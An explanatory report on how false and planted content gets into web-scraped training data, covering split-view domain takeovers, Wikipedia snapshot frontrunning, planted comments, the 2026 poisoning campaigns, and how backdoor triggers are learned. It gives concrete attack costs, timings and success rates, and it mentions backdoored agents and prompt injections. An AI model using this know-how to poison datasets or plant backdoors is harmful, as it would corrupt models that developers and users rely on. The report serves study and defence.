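# Backdoors, accuracy loss and bias from web-scraped training data

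## What web-scraped training data is, and what integrity means for it

Web-scraped training data is text, images and other material that automated programs copy from public web pages for training AI models. The models behind today's chatbots learned most of their general knowledge from it. It is cheap and plentiful, but no one guarantees that it is reliable. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey of attacks on training data, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues wrote that developers harvest it from "anonymous and unverified sources on the web".

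Some of what the programs copy is wrong, and people have planted or altered some of the material to change the models trained on it. Either kind can leave a model with a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It can also cause extra errors on one subject or a consistent bias across many answers.

### From web page to dataset

Most large text datasets start with Common Crawl, a foundation that copies billions of web pages a month and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The August archive came from 40.2 million hosts and included 0.7 billion addresses new to the crawler, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Looking at just those new addresses, one per second without a break, would take a person about 22 years.

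Developers discard most of a raw crawl because it is unusable. One of the best-documented cases is Dolma 3, the open corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 language models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 104 Common Crawl archives reaching to the end of 2024. They first ran text extraction, which strips out a page's code and keeps the readable text, and got 252.6 billion documents. They then filtered these documents with simple rules. They used a blocklist of addresses to remove spam and adult sites, and other rules to drop documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. They also used a language detector to remove non-English documents. About 38.8 billion documents remained after this filtering.

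Deduplication followed, because crawlers revisit the same pages and websites copy one another. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents. A further pass removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, keeping only the most recently crawled version of each. This affects integrity because, if someone adds a false sentence to an otherwise unchanged page, the altered version can be the one kept. After a last pass over repeated passages inside documents, 9.7 billion documents remained.

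The team then sorted these documents into 24 topics and scored each document for quality, using a small classifier trained to tell chatbot-style answers and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text. It dropped low-scoring documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times in the final mix. The mix also included academic papers, code and some smaller sources, and totaled 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.9 billion documents. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens.

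Dolma 3 is not especially large. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, including web text that went through much the same steps. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) offer an open collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages.

No step in this process checks whether a statement is true. The rules count characters and words, and the quality classifier responds to style. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, add that such filters keep or reject whole documents and are not designed to detect planted text. A bad comment under a good article is therefore kept or rejected along with the article.

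### How a model learns from it

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the first and longest, a language model works through the corpus and predicts each token from the ones before it. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity that training reduces is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is large when the text surprised the model. After each batch of text, the training program nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the same text would surprise it a little less. The documents are not stored as such. What remains of them is their combined effect on the weights.

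Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. The model learns by imitating sample answers, comparing better and worse answers, and attempting tasks that a program or another model scores. This stage uses far less data, which is more closely managed. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining and its follow-up stages, and about nine on post-training. Most of the web's influence comes during those 47 days, including the follow-up stages, which also used selected web pages.

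### What integrity means

"Integrity" has a narrow meaning in computer security, where the term comes from. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data without authority or by accident. Shirey treats the accuracy of the information and the trustworthiness of its source as separate matters, and calls the first "correctness integrity" while warning that the term is neither well known nor precisely defined. The glossary entry *data integrity* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists several variants of the definition, none of which requires the data to be true.

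In this report, training samples have integrity when they are what their collector takes them to be, which means they are correct and have not been altered since someone collected or checked them. The narrower sense of integrity, that data is unaltered, is enough for a bank's backup tapes. Training data must also be correct because a model that learns from a perfect copy of a false page still learns something false.

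A sample can easily be unaltered but incorrect. For example, if the owner of a photograph of a wolf uploads it with the caption "husky", the crawler copies the wrong caption faithfully, and every later comparison of the files shows that they are identical.

The reverse case takes more work. Some image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses, so that each user downloads the pictures afresh. Suppose a curator checks a picture of a dog with the label "dog", and the site's owner later swaps in a version with slightly changed pixels. It still shows a dog, so the label is right, but it is no longer the picture that the curator checked. Goldblum and colleagues describe how an attacker can choose such pixels. The attacker picks a target image t that the model should get wrong, starts from an innocent image b, and searches for the image x that minimises

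‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f is the part of a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the target. The second term, weighted by β, keeps x looking like the innocent picture. A model trained on enough of these images learns to classify the target as a dog. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

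An attacker could also alter the picture before any crawler collects it. The sample would then meet both conditions, because it has not changed since collection and its label is correct, but the collector would be wrong to believe it is an ordinary photograph of a dog. The definition therefore has to begin with what the collector takes the sample to be.

Three awkward cases test the definition further.

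Satire is deliberately false, but a collector who keeps it as satire has the data they think they have. Text extraction may introduce a problem. If the site's name in a banner was the only sign that an article was a joke, and the extraction program discarded the banner, the article reaches the model as a false news report. The error then comes from the pipeline, and the satirist is not to blame.

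An outdated fact was correct when someone wrote it. The encyclopedia articles in Dolma 3 date from March 2023, and any that name a serving head of government are accurate as records of that month. They become incorrect samples only if the date is lost and the text is taken to describe the present. This is a weakness in the definition, because web pages often have no reliable date and someone who collects billions of them has no particular belief about any one page.

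When a true claim is repeated a million times in web-scraped data, each copy looks harmless on its own. If the copies accumulated without coordination, the data keeps its integrity, and the problem is that the claim is overrepresented. Deduplication will remove identical copies but not a million paraphrases. If one company wrote them all so that models would favour its product, the data lacks integrity even though the claim is true, because the collector mistakes one advertiser's text for the separate remarks of a million people.

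Representativeness is whether the proportions of a whole collection reflect the world, or the people who will use the model. Dolma 3 is English-only by design, but an English-only corpus could still be correct in every line. Quality, as the filters measure it, is also distinct from accuracy. A fluent article full of invented figures can score well, and a misspelled forum post with the right answer can score badly. Copyright status is a legal fact about a text and has no bearing on its accuracy. A medical handbook old enough to be out of copyright may recommend bloodletting, for example. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) presents about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text, which settles many questions about permission but not whether the text is accurate.

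### Manipulated and incorrect samples

A manipulated sample was altered or planted by someone to change a model. An incorrect sample is wrong without that purpose, such as a photo of a wolf labeled "husky". The two differ in their history, but the files themselves can be identical.

Training does not distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood, because the training loss L depends only on the tokens. If a careless blogger and a propagandist publish the same false sentence in the same surrounding text, both copies change the weights in the same direction and by the same amount.

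Models do respond to signs of reliability. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports experiments that fine-tuned a language model in two stages on statements that gave new names to well-known people. Each statement carried one of two tags, and in the first stage one tag marked a reliable source and the other an unreliable one. In the second stage, the model absorbed new statements more when they carried the reliable tag. False text on a page that looks authoritative may therefore do more harm than the same text on a page that looks like junk. Signs of reliability don't rule out false text, because an attacker can imitate them and a good encyclopedia can still contain honest mistakes.

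The distinction between honest errors and deliberate attacks still matters to a developer. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, an attacker can study the developer's filters and design data to get past them, especially when the developer has published them.

### Training and live search

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. The program fetches a page and gives the model its text along with the user's question, and the model writes its reply from both. If the page is false, the reply may be false too, but the model's weights don't change, so the error goes away once the page is corrected or search is switched off. An error learned in training is present in every copy of the model, and it remains when search is off and after the source page is gone.

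One page can do harm both when a model reads it live and when a model trains on it. In its July 2026 archive, Common Crawl examined 584,107 files named llms.txt, which site owners publish for language models to read. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system that reads them. These were probably aimed at models reading the site live, but they are now also in an archive that developers use for training. The rest of this report is about what models learn in training.

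### Three effects, told apart by where the model goes wrong

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces notation for repairing a model when its developer has found only some of the bad data. The notation is also useful before any repair. S_tr is the whole training set, and S_m is the bad part of it, called the affected samples. D_m, the affected domain, is the set of inputs on which a model performs worse because it learned from S_m. S_m is a fixed list of samples, but D_m consists mostly of inputs that no user has submitted yet, and it can be large even when S_m is small.

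Goel and colleagues' formal definition restricts S_m to samples that an adversary manipulated. But their abstract refers to "manipulated or incorrect" data, and they note that labellers who misread their instructions can mix up two classes without an adversary. In this report, S_m includes both manipulated and incorrect samples, because the wider definition is more useful.

The effects differ in the shape of D_m, which determines whether an ordinary test would expose them. Developers usually test a model on examples kept out of training and report the percentage it gets right. If a proportion p of the test examples fall inside D_m, and the bad samples lower accuracy there by d percentage points without changing it elsewhere, the overall score drops by p × d percentage points.

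With a backdoor, D_m consists of the inputs that contain the trigger. In one of Goel and colleagues' experiments, the trigger is a white pattern at the bottom right of an image, covering 0.3% of the pixels, and the model learns to assign any image with the pattern to one fixed class. Ordinary test images don't have the pattern, so p is zero and the score does not change even if the model fails on every triggered image.

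In domain-specific accuracy loss, D_m is one class, subject or group of inputs. Goel and colleagues produced it by swapping labels between cats and dogs in a ten-class dataset, and between maples and oaks in a hundred-class dataset. If accuracy on the two confused classes falls by 20 points and all classes are equally common in the test set, overall accuracy drops by 4 points with ten classes, which a developer would probably notice. With a hundred classes it drops by 0.4 points, which is easy to put down to chance. To see the loss, a developer has to score each class separately. Even that fails if the test images are mislabelled in the same way as the training images, because the model's wrong answers then count as right.

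With systematic bias, D_m covers many inputs and has no clear boundary. An accuracy score counts errors but not whom they affect, so twenty errors that all disadvantage the same group lower it as much as twenty scattered ones. Often there is also no right answer to score against. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Standard tests of mathematics or general knowledge would not detect such a bias, so the researchers gave the model pairs of statements that were identical except for swapped company names and recorded which one it rated as more probable. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the statement for the favoured company 52.5% of the time after clean pretraining and 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Post-training removed most of that shift.

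The effects can overlap. The bias in Graf and colleagues' work is limited to comparisons between two firms, so it is nearly as narrow as a bias about a single subject. Goel and colleagues treat mislabelling between two classes as a possible source of systematic bias. They also caution that D_m can be hard to identify, either because an attacker is hiding the real target or because the attacker aimed to lower accuracy everywhere.

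## How false and planted content gets into scraped datasets

To change a model through web data, an attacker must first get the planted text or image into the copy that a developer trains on. For years, most researchers assumed the attacker could already edit the training set, and studied what happened next. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could edit it, and found two cheap ways to do so. Other researchers have since examined public comment sections as another route, and in 2026 groups of volunteers began openly trying to spoil training data. A lot of false content gets in without an attacker, because ordinary mistakes enter the data by the same paths.

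### Web addresses whose content changes

Some image datasets list the web addresses of pictures and leave out the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption that a program took from the page where the picture appeared. Users run a program to download the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after the list came out.

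The list of addresses stays the same, but whoever controls a site can change what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later user see different content at the same address. An attacker does not have to break into the site, because domain names are leased. When an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and answer requests for the old pictures.

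The team measured how many images were exposed in this way in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired only if lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, all failed to find it, and as buyable only if a registrar also listed it for sale. They concluded that an attacker with $1,000 could control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the revised paper gives lower figures for the same datasets, from 0.01% to 0.61%. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000.

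Older lists have generally decayed further, as a selection of the revised figures shows:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
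| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

A new list can be vulnerable too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of about 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the sites they collected first had lapsed by then.

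The attack works only if people are still downloading these datasets. To check, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. To separate dataset users from search engines and other visitors, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on the purchased domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

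The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions, which are in the published list, but Carlini and colleagues showed that replacing the pictures can be enough to mislead a model. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they chose 1,000 captions containing a word such as "apple" and replaced all the matching pictures with copies of one unrelated picture. They did this for ten words and trained a model to match pictures with text. The model gave six of the ten unrelated pictures the wrong label the team had chosen. In a parallel test using captions marked as unsafe in the dataset, nine out of ten harmless pictures set off a filter for explicit images. Each target required changing 0.00025% of the dataset.

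The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash. The curator publishes a hash beside each web address, and the download program computes the hash of whatever it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. This blocks split-view poisoning if the curator computed the hash before any tampering.

Requiring an exact hash match also blocks many harmless images, because websites constantly resize, crop and recompress them. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would discard 1.8 million available images. A perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would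 keep many of them, and COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to fool a perceptual hash.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, began to publish cryptographic hashes. The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, and the team thinks many users would rather skip the check and have more data. Optional checks may often go unused. Two older face datasets had published hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

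In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Datasig*, which presents a tool that condenses a dataset into a short fingerprint, so that people can compare two datasets without exchanging the data. The fingerprint is based on MinHash, a method for estimating how much two collections overlap. It can help establish which version of a dataset a model learned from, but it is poorly suited to catching small changes. If an attacker swaps 0.01% of the items, a standard MinHash signature of 1,000 values has about a four in five chance of staying exactly the same.

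### Edits timed to a scheduled snapshot

Some datasets include the content itself, copied at regular intervals. Wikipedia, for example, asks developers not to crawl the live site and publishes complete copies for them to download. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But if an article is copied before a false sentence is removed, the sentence stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for deliberately timing a malicious edit so that it is copied before it is undone.

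The attacker needs to know when the program will copy a given article. When the team studied it, the program started copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Using public records of past edits, the team could usually predict when it would copy an article to within about half an hour. They also found that about 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted had lasted more than an hour.

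A planted edit gets into the copy if it arrives in time and nobody removes it first. The team combined the two conditions in an average over all N articles:

A = (1/N) Σ (1 − rᵢ)(1 − lᵢ)

rᵢ is the probability that a volunteer reverts the edit to article i before the program copies it, and lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes too late to be copied and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier lowers the risk of missing the copy but gives volunteers more time to revert the edit. With the best timing, A was 6.5%.

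This figure makes more sense as a rough success rate for a single attempt than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how people often quote it. Poisoning that share would take an attempt on every article, and Wikipedia would limit or ban the accounts involved long before that. Even as a success rate, the figure is conservative, because the team made pessimistic assumptions wherever the timing was uncertain. An attacker who cared about one article could also try again at the next snapshot. The team worked entirely from past records and made no edits themselves.

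The same calculation for 35 other language editions gave a higher figure than for English in 22 of them. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Small editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied.

The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot on a model depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. BERT, a language model from 2018, got more than three quarters of its training words from English Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Multilingual datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do, and snapshot timing is often easiest to predict for the non-English editions.

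Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit. If the copying took 24 hours in random order, an edit that lasted that long would have roughly a 10% chance of being copied. Wikipedia could also wait before publishing a snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Within five minutes, volunteers catch about half of the edits they eventually revert, and within a day they catch about 90%. Waiting a day would therefore cut the vandalism left in the snapshot from 50% to 10% of the original amount.

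Both calculations use averages for the whole encyclopedia. On a quiet article, or in an edition with few volunteers, a bad edit can last much longer, and an attacker with several accounts can put it back. Neither defence helps if nobody recognises the edit as false, so a plausible wrong date can survive a day's delay.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The timing of the snapshots may not have changed much since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, still said the snapshots happened twice a month at known times.

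### Comments on other people's pages

Expired domains and Wikipedia make up a small part of the web. Comment sections are spread much more widely, and they let strangers add text to pages they don't own. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would get through the process that produced Dolma 3. They call the result the inclusion probability, meaning the chance that content planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set. It is the product of three numbers:

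P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, and ran the program that extracts readable text. The extracted text still contained the planted content 71.9% of the time.

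Filtering removed far more. Only 28.8% of the remaining pages passed the simple rules on length, repetition and the like. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% passed all three stages.

The planted comments contributed little to these losses. Pages with their original comments got through 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had the language model GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Because the filters evaluate whole pages, a comment's chance of surviving depends mostly on the rest of the page.

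The 0.13% figure is the approximate share of all pages in the crawl that would carry planted text into the training set if someone tried to plant it on every page. Most pages in the crawl have no comments at all. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is higher than Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the comparison assumes an attacker who tries billions of pages.

An attacker with a more modest goal can estimate the number of attempts needed by dividing the number of documents wanted by the probability that an attempt succeeds. At 0.13%, planting 250 documents, which was enough in some backdoor experiments, would take attempts on about 190,000 random pages. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. About 4% of the comments that do appear on a page reach the training set (0.719 × 0.055), so the attacker would need roughly 6,300 posted comments.

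The true figure may well be lower, since a page that shows comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, took posts without an account. If the attacker used only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of attempts would rise from 190,000 to 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some posts. The researchers could not measure how many, because they posted only to test sites on their own computers.

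The simulation put comments into pages that the crawler had already saved. A real attacker would also need the crawler to return to the page before someone deletes the comment. However, an attacker who studies an open model's published data sources and filters could choose pages more effectively than by random sampling. Other companies' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements fails as a way to plant text in Common Crawl, although it looks easier than other routes because anyone can pay an advertising network to put words on thousands of pages. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, and the networks fill their slots only when a browser runs those scripts. Of 1.06 million advertising slots in the crawl data, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

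Some crawlers do run the programs that fill advertising slots, so the team loaded 10,000 pages again with such a crawler. Most slots now filled up, but 76% of them held a separate frame that browser security rules keep apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable words, but these were topic suggestions from Google or stray pieces of code, none written by advertisers. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. The team left out sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page itself and a crawler could copy like any other text.

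Graf and colleagues suggest several defences against content planted in comments, but did not test them. Developers could strip out comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the main article. They could also give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare successive crawls and flag text that users have added. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast anyone can post. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to WordPress could have a wide effect.

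Removing every comment would discard a lot of useful data, because on a forum or question-and-answer site the posts are the reason to collect the page. Comparing crawls avoids that loss but flags every legitimate new comment along with the planted ones, so a person or program still has to tell them apart.

### Organised campaigns in 2026

The research described so far used simulations, but in January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain invited website owners to poison AI training data in practice. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project supplies links for owners to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. One of them told the technology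 news site The Register that members work for major US AI companies.

Landymore gives no evidence that any of this code reached a model's training data, and notes that AI companies might be able to filter it out. A project that recruits in public has to give its links to strangers, so an AI developer can get the same links and block them. Blocking would be harder if site owners copied the code to their own sites, where it would be mixed in with the faulty code that programmers publish by accident.

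A Reddit group with a similar aim started the same month. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison, though Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. Members write absurd news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One example in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* is a headline about US regulators classifying vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup.

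The group's best-known success came in June 2026, when members falsely posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary presented the same date and cause of death as fact.

Live search explains this case much better than poisoned training data does, though some accounts treat it as a case of poisoned training. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation that appears to blame the training data. But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the answer cited two websites for the claim. The dates also fit training poorly, because the answer appeared within weeks of the supposed death, which is less time than it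 took to train Olmo 3. By August the summary appeared to have been corrected, which also fits live search better.

Businesses have also been planting text for commercial reasons. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported in June 2026 that moderators of a Reddit group on biohacking, the attempt to improve one's own body, had accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of secretly flooding the group with posts for AI chatbots to pick up. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a company, RedRover, that sells brand placements on Reddit specifically to change AI search results. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether someone calls this poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their perspective.

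All of these cases concern answers that draw on live search. The same posts could later enter training data if they are still online when a crawler next visits. Prompt injections found in Common Crawl show that planted text has reached the archives developers use. But none of the reports on these campaigns traces a particular false post into a finished training set or shows that it changed a trained model.

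Reddit told AdNews that it uses moderators, account bans and language models against coordinated fake posts, and that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. It has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the group clearly satirical. This is fair for human readers, who can see the group's name and the other jokes on the page, but text extraction may remove those signs, as it can with any satire.

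### Ordinary mistakes

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried out a split-view attack, but mostly found ordinary changes to web content. They compared LAION-400M as first released in 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed, according to a measure sensitive enough to detect small alterations. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing that looked malicious.

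Researchers found that one domain in Conceptual Captions 3M now belonged to a domain-name speculator, who returned an advertisement for every image request. The captions in the dataset had not changed, so a model trained on a fresh download could learn to associate that advertisement with a caption such as "a lighthouse at sunset". A split-view attack works the same way, but the speculator presumably wanted to sell advertising, not to influence AI models.

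Other captions are wrong from the start. The programs that build these datasets usually take the caption from the page's code, where the site's owner may have typed a file name or a joke, or used one description for a whole album. Converting pages to text can also introduce errors. In Graf and colleagues' test, the program lost 28% of comments. If one of them was a reader's correction of a mistake in the article, the dataset would contain the mistake but not the correction. Missing background information can also make a correct record misleading. The NSA and its partners give the example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. If nobody records the switch, every later number will be copied accurately but misread as miles.

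Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random error. If a thousand people each mislabel a different picture in a different way, the mistakes push the model in many directions and largely cancel out. But honest mistakes can also be systematic. If a popular gardening site labels all its maples as oaks, every copy of those labels pushes the model toward the same error, and the result resembles the deliberate label swaps in Goel and colleagues' experiments.

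Hashes don't help with errors that were already present when the curator computed them. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for agreement between websites, for example by keeping an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This would remove isolated errors and force an attacker to plant the same material in many places. But websites copy from one another, so a widespread mistake can still pass the test. The test would also remove a correct caption that appears on only one specialist site.

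### Official guidance

The NSA wrote its 2025 guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies consider split-view and frontrunning poisoning viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data, since neither takes much skill. Their advice on both largely follows Carlini and colleagues. They tell curators to publish hashes and to download their own lists again periodically to check for changes. They also want developers to sign a dataset digitally when it arrives and store it in a database that records every later change.

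These measures protect data from the moment someone collects it. They don't address pages that were already false by then, and the agencies say that crawled web pages are a harder problem. No trusted curator has reviewed the pages, and no approved original exists from which to compute a hash. The agencies recommend the agreement test, and they advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist. That is a drastic suggestion for the developer of a general chatbot, who relies mostly on web pages. The agencies call the filtering of bad data at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method.

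They also suggest that buyers ask for a certificate stating that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a supplier who has never looked for compromised data can truthfully sign it.

NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, accepts that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. It classifies poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal. Besides backdoors, it covers availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, and targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance scores because the damage is broad. Poison Fountain's organisers want this kind of general damage. If they succeeded, the developer would probably notice before releasing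 the model, though an attack with a narrower goal would be harder to catch.

### Has it happened to a deployed model?

There is still no well-documented case of an outsider changing a deployed model by planting material in scraped training data. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote, and they found none when they searched for one. The incidents of 2026 either involved live search or, like Poison Fountain, came with no evidence that the material reached a model.

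This is less reassuring than it may seem. Carlini and colleagues could search for tampering only because they had the original files of one dataset and numerical summaries of the original images in another. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run a similar check. A backdoor would also have no visible effect until someone used its trigger.

A simpler reason attacks on training may be rare so far is that their results take longer to see. A company that plants a post for live search can see within days whether chatbots repeat it, and can adjust the next one. Someone who plants the same post for training has to wait months for a new model, without knowing whether the post got past the filters.

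## Backdoors that a trigger sets off

A backdoor is the effect of bad training data that a developer is least likely to notice, because the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger can be a few white pixels, an odd string of characters or an ordinary file path. Early researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers. In 2026, researchers showed that poisoned web text can make an AI agent issue an attacker's command on its user's computer.

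### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model does what the attacker chose when the trigger is in the input and behaves normally otherwise. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) treated both behaviors as the attacker's goals. The model must do well enough on ordinary test images for a customer to accept it, and it must answer differently from an honestly trained model whenever the trigger is present.

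Researchers measure each condition with a rate. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use definitions that amount to:

attack success rate = P(f(x ⊕ δ) = a)

false triggering rate = P(f(x) = a)

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary input, x ⊕ δ is the same input with the trigger added, and a is the behaviour the attacker wants. Both rates matter because a model that calls every road sign a speed-limit sign has an attack success rate of 100%, even though it is just inaccurate and has no backdoor.

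Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that a model already has, even if it was trained without tampering, and the attacker must use whatever alteration works. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger in advance and training creates the weakness. Gu and colleagues point to an earlier attack on stop signs that had to compute special sticker patterns to fool a model trained without tampering, whereas their own attack worked with a plain yellow square. A researcher can tell the two apart by showing the same trigger to a model trained on clean data. If that model also fails, the failure doesn't require a backdoor.

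A prompt injection works because models tend to follow instructions in the text they read, so even a model with perfect training data can be vulnerable. A backdoor trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction, because the link between the trigger and the behaviour is in the model's weights. An attacker can deliver a trigger the same way as an injection, for example by hiding it in a web page, and a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions may miss it.

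Models also memorise passages that they saw many times in training, such as a software licence, and can recite them when given the opening words. A backdoor differs because it also works on inputs that the attacker never wrote. The distinction is less clear when the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed piece of text, because the model has to memorise that text to produce it in new situations.

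### How training turns a patch into a rule

Gu and colleagues' simplest experiment used a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They picked training images at random, made copies with a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies a wrong label. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the originals and the copies.

Goel and colleagues' white patch is a version of the same attack. Suppose the altered photographs show cats, ships and trucks, but all are labelled "airplane". A model could memorise each photograph separately, but the patch is the only feature they share, so learning the single rule "patch means airplane" lowers the loss on all of them.

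A simplified model shows why learning this rule need not make the classifier worse at anything else. Let c(x) be 1 if image x contains the patch and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose training can add w × c(x) to the model's score for the attacker's class t. For an image with label y, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

c(x) × (pₜ(x) − [y = t])

where pₜ(x) is the probability the model gives to class t, and [y = t] is 1 if the image's label is t and 0 otherwise. Training moves w in the direction that lowers the loss. For a clean image, c(x) is 0, so the slope is 0 and the image has no effect on w. For a poisoned image, the slope is pₜ(x) − 1. This is negative until the model is certain of the attacker's class, so every update raises w.

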